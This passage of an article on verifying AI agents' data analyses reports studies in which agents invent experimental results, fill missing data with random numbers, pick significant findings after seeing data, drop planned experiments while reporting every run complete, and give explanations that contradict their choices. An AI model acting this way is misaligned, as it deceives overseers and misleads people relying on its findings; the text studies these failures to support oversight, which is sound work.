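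A simple search for each reported value accepts 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, for the same reason. The researchers therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly sourced. It certified only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest were also correct, so a person still has to check them. The program uses no cryptography and needs only the agent's files.

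Some AI agents also invent results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a writing agent that made up experimental results when a reviewer asked for more experiments, sometimes even after being explicitly told not to. The agent couldn't have proved those results, because no run had produced them. But *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes agents in the earth sciences that failed to download some data, filled the missing variables with random numbers and presented them as the output of a scientific model. That program did run, so its output would have a valid proof. The developers now use a simple automatic check that stops any program with this pattern.

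### Correct statistics, false findings

An analysis can also mislead when every number in it is correct. Statisticians often call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as striking when there is no real effect, is at most 5%. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated a trial of an employment program with 2,000 participants. The trial measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, twice each, and the program affected none of them. When the researchers asked AI agents for one "compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

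The programs behind these findings were sound. On fresh data that also contained no effects, they gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the expected 5%. The error came from choosing what to report after looking at the data. With 18 independent outcomes, at least one would look significant by chance 60% of the time. Each reported p-value could have come with a valid proof, and nearly all of Luna's findings would still have been false.

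An AI system's analysis can also go wrong when it draws a conclusion from its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code 20 times on the immigration data, then again with an instruction to select results that supported the hypothesis. The share of runs in which Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) collected 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, with the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate fixed in advance. An AI auditor rejected about a third of them for faults such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. Results still differed among the rest, in some cases in the direction of the effect. Depending on the dataset, agents told to look hard for support for the hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told the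 hypothesis was implausible.

Some of these biases may fade as models improve. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing assigned beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment of this kind on immigration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still tended to find what its assigned belief favored, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna did not. However, GPT-6-Luna also reported significant effects in 98% of the datasets that had none, so a model that resists one kind of bias can still show the other.

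### Fixing the plan first

An overseer can prevent this kind of selection by fixing the whole analysis before the AI system sees the data. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that this also removes much of the flexibility that makes such agents useful. With a billion records, the retailer can avoid most of that loss by letting the system explore ten million of them, having it commit to a program, and then running the program on the rest. This protects against patterns that arise by chance in the first ten million, but not against an unusual year, which affects both parts.

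A plan is of little use unless someone compares the result with it. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code planned about 20 statistical models per run on average and ended up with 53. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of its schedule, and then based its completion check on that schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. A proof of computation can help by showing that the reported number came from the program the retailer approved in advance.

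If nobody fixed a plan, replaying the agent can show how strongly the result influenced its choice. Gunsilius and colleagues draw random parts of the data and run the chosen analysis on each one. They separate the parts where the result looks at least as striking as in the original from the others. They then give each part to a fresh copy of the agent and count how often it picks the same analysis. If u is the reported p-value, and a and b are the shares of copies that pick the analysis again in the striking and the other parts, the corrected p-value is

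ua/(ua + (1 − u)b).

In one test on the immigration data, Luna reported a p-value of 0.0123. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 striking parts and in 32 of the 500 others. This difference raises the p-value to about 0.03, which is still significant.

In simulated trials with no effects, 640 replays per analysis reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. But with 240 replays and a moderate real effect on employment, this correction detected an effect in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. The method also assumes that the agent would choose the same analysis reasonably often, which is unlikely after a request as vague as "find me something interesting". If the retailer can plan the analysis in advance, doing so takes less computation and detects real effects more often.

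### Re-running the code

If the retailer has the data and the program, it can rerun the program. Adding up a billion refunds takes about a minute. A general proof system would need thousands of times as much computing power to prove the same run, so the proof makes sense only if the overseer can't get the data or a large enough machine.

Re-running part of the program takes even less computation. Suppose the AI system reports a refund total for each of the retailer's 1,000 stores. The overseer adds up the 1,000 totals and recalculates 30 of them, chosen at random. If 100 of the totals are wrong, the overseer has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. Like other spot checks, this one can easily miss rare errors. If only one total is wrong, the overseer has a 3% chance of finding it.

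Mistakes in method usually affect many stores, so a small sample can reveal them, but only if the overseer writes its own short program. Running the AI system's code again would miss the same partial refunds. A new program that uses the raw records to answer "how much money did customers get back?" would give a different total for every southern store in the sample that paid partial refunds. The overseer can also change one rule at a time, such as which statuses count as refunds, and see how much the result changes, whereas a proof covers only the version that the prover ran.

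Running the agent again tests its choices rather than its arithmetic. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models produced different analyses even with identical settings, and recommended many runs with models from at least two providers. If ten agents work independently and only half blame the supplier, the retailer knows the explanation depends on choices the report may not mention. Agreement among all ten would not rule out a shared mistake.

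### Questioning the system

The overseer can also ask the AI system to explain its choices, but explanations alone are weak evidence. In the immigration test, Luna wrote that trying further outcomes was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", yet it picked its analysis about two and a half times as often when the result looked striking.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore counts only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim. The person writes a complete list of J requirements before the conversation and draws one at random in each round. The system supplies the relevant records, and the person compares them with the originals. If at least one requirement fails, each draw hits a failed one with probability at least 1/J. If the person carries out a check correctly with probability c, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

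1 − c/J.

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this bound. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of believing a false claim, and rejects it as soon as a check fails. The guarantee holds even if the system adapts its answers to earlier questions.

For a short list, random checks take longer than checking every requirement. The person needs 119 passed checks for a list of 40 requirements if the reviewer is right 99.9% of the time and the person accepts a 5% risk of missing a false claim. Random checks save work when a false claim would have to break many requirements. If a report has 4,000 numbers and the person only wants to rule out that 5% or more are wrong, 59 passed checks are enough.

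The reviewer has to be very reliable, because one mistaken rejection ends the review. If the AI system always answers adequately, a correct report passes those 59 checks at least 94% of the time. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the review takes 62 checks and that minimum falls to about 4%. The reviewer may also follow up on suspicious answers, as long as a fixed share of the checks remains random. The paper tests the idea only with language models in both roles, so we don't know how reliable real reviewers would be.

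The method works only for claims that are definitely true or false, so it could cover the retailer's refund total but not the explanation that the supplier was to blame. It also checks only what is on the list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 decisions Bertran and colleagues recovered from their AI analyses did not fit their prepared list of choices. It also notes that at least one of those unlisted decisions changed the conclusion.
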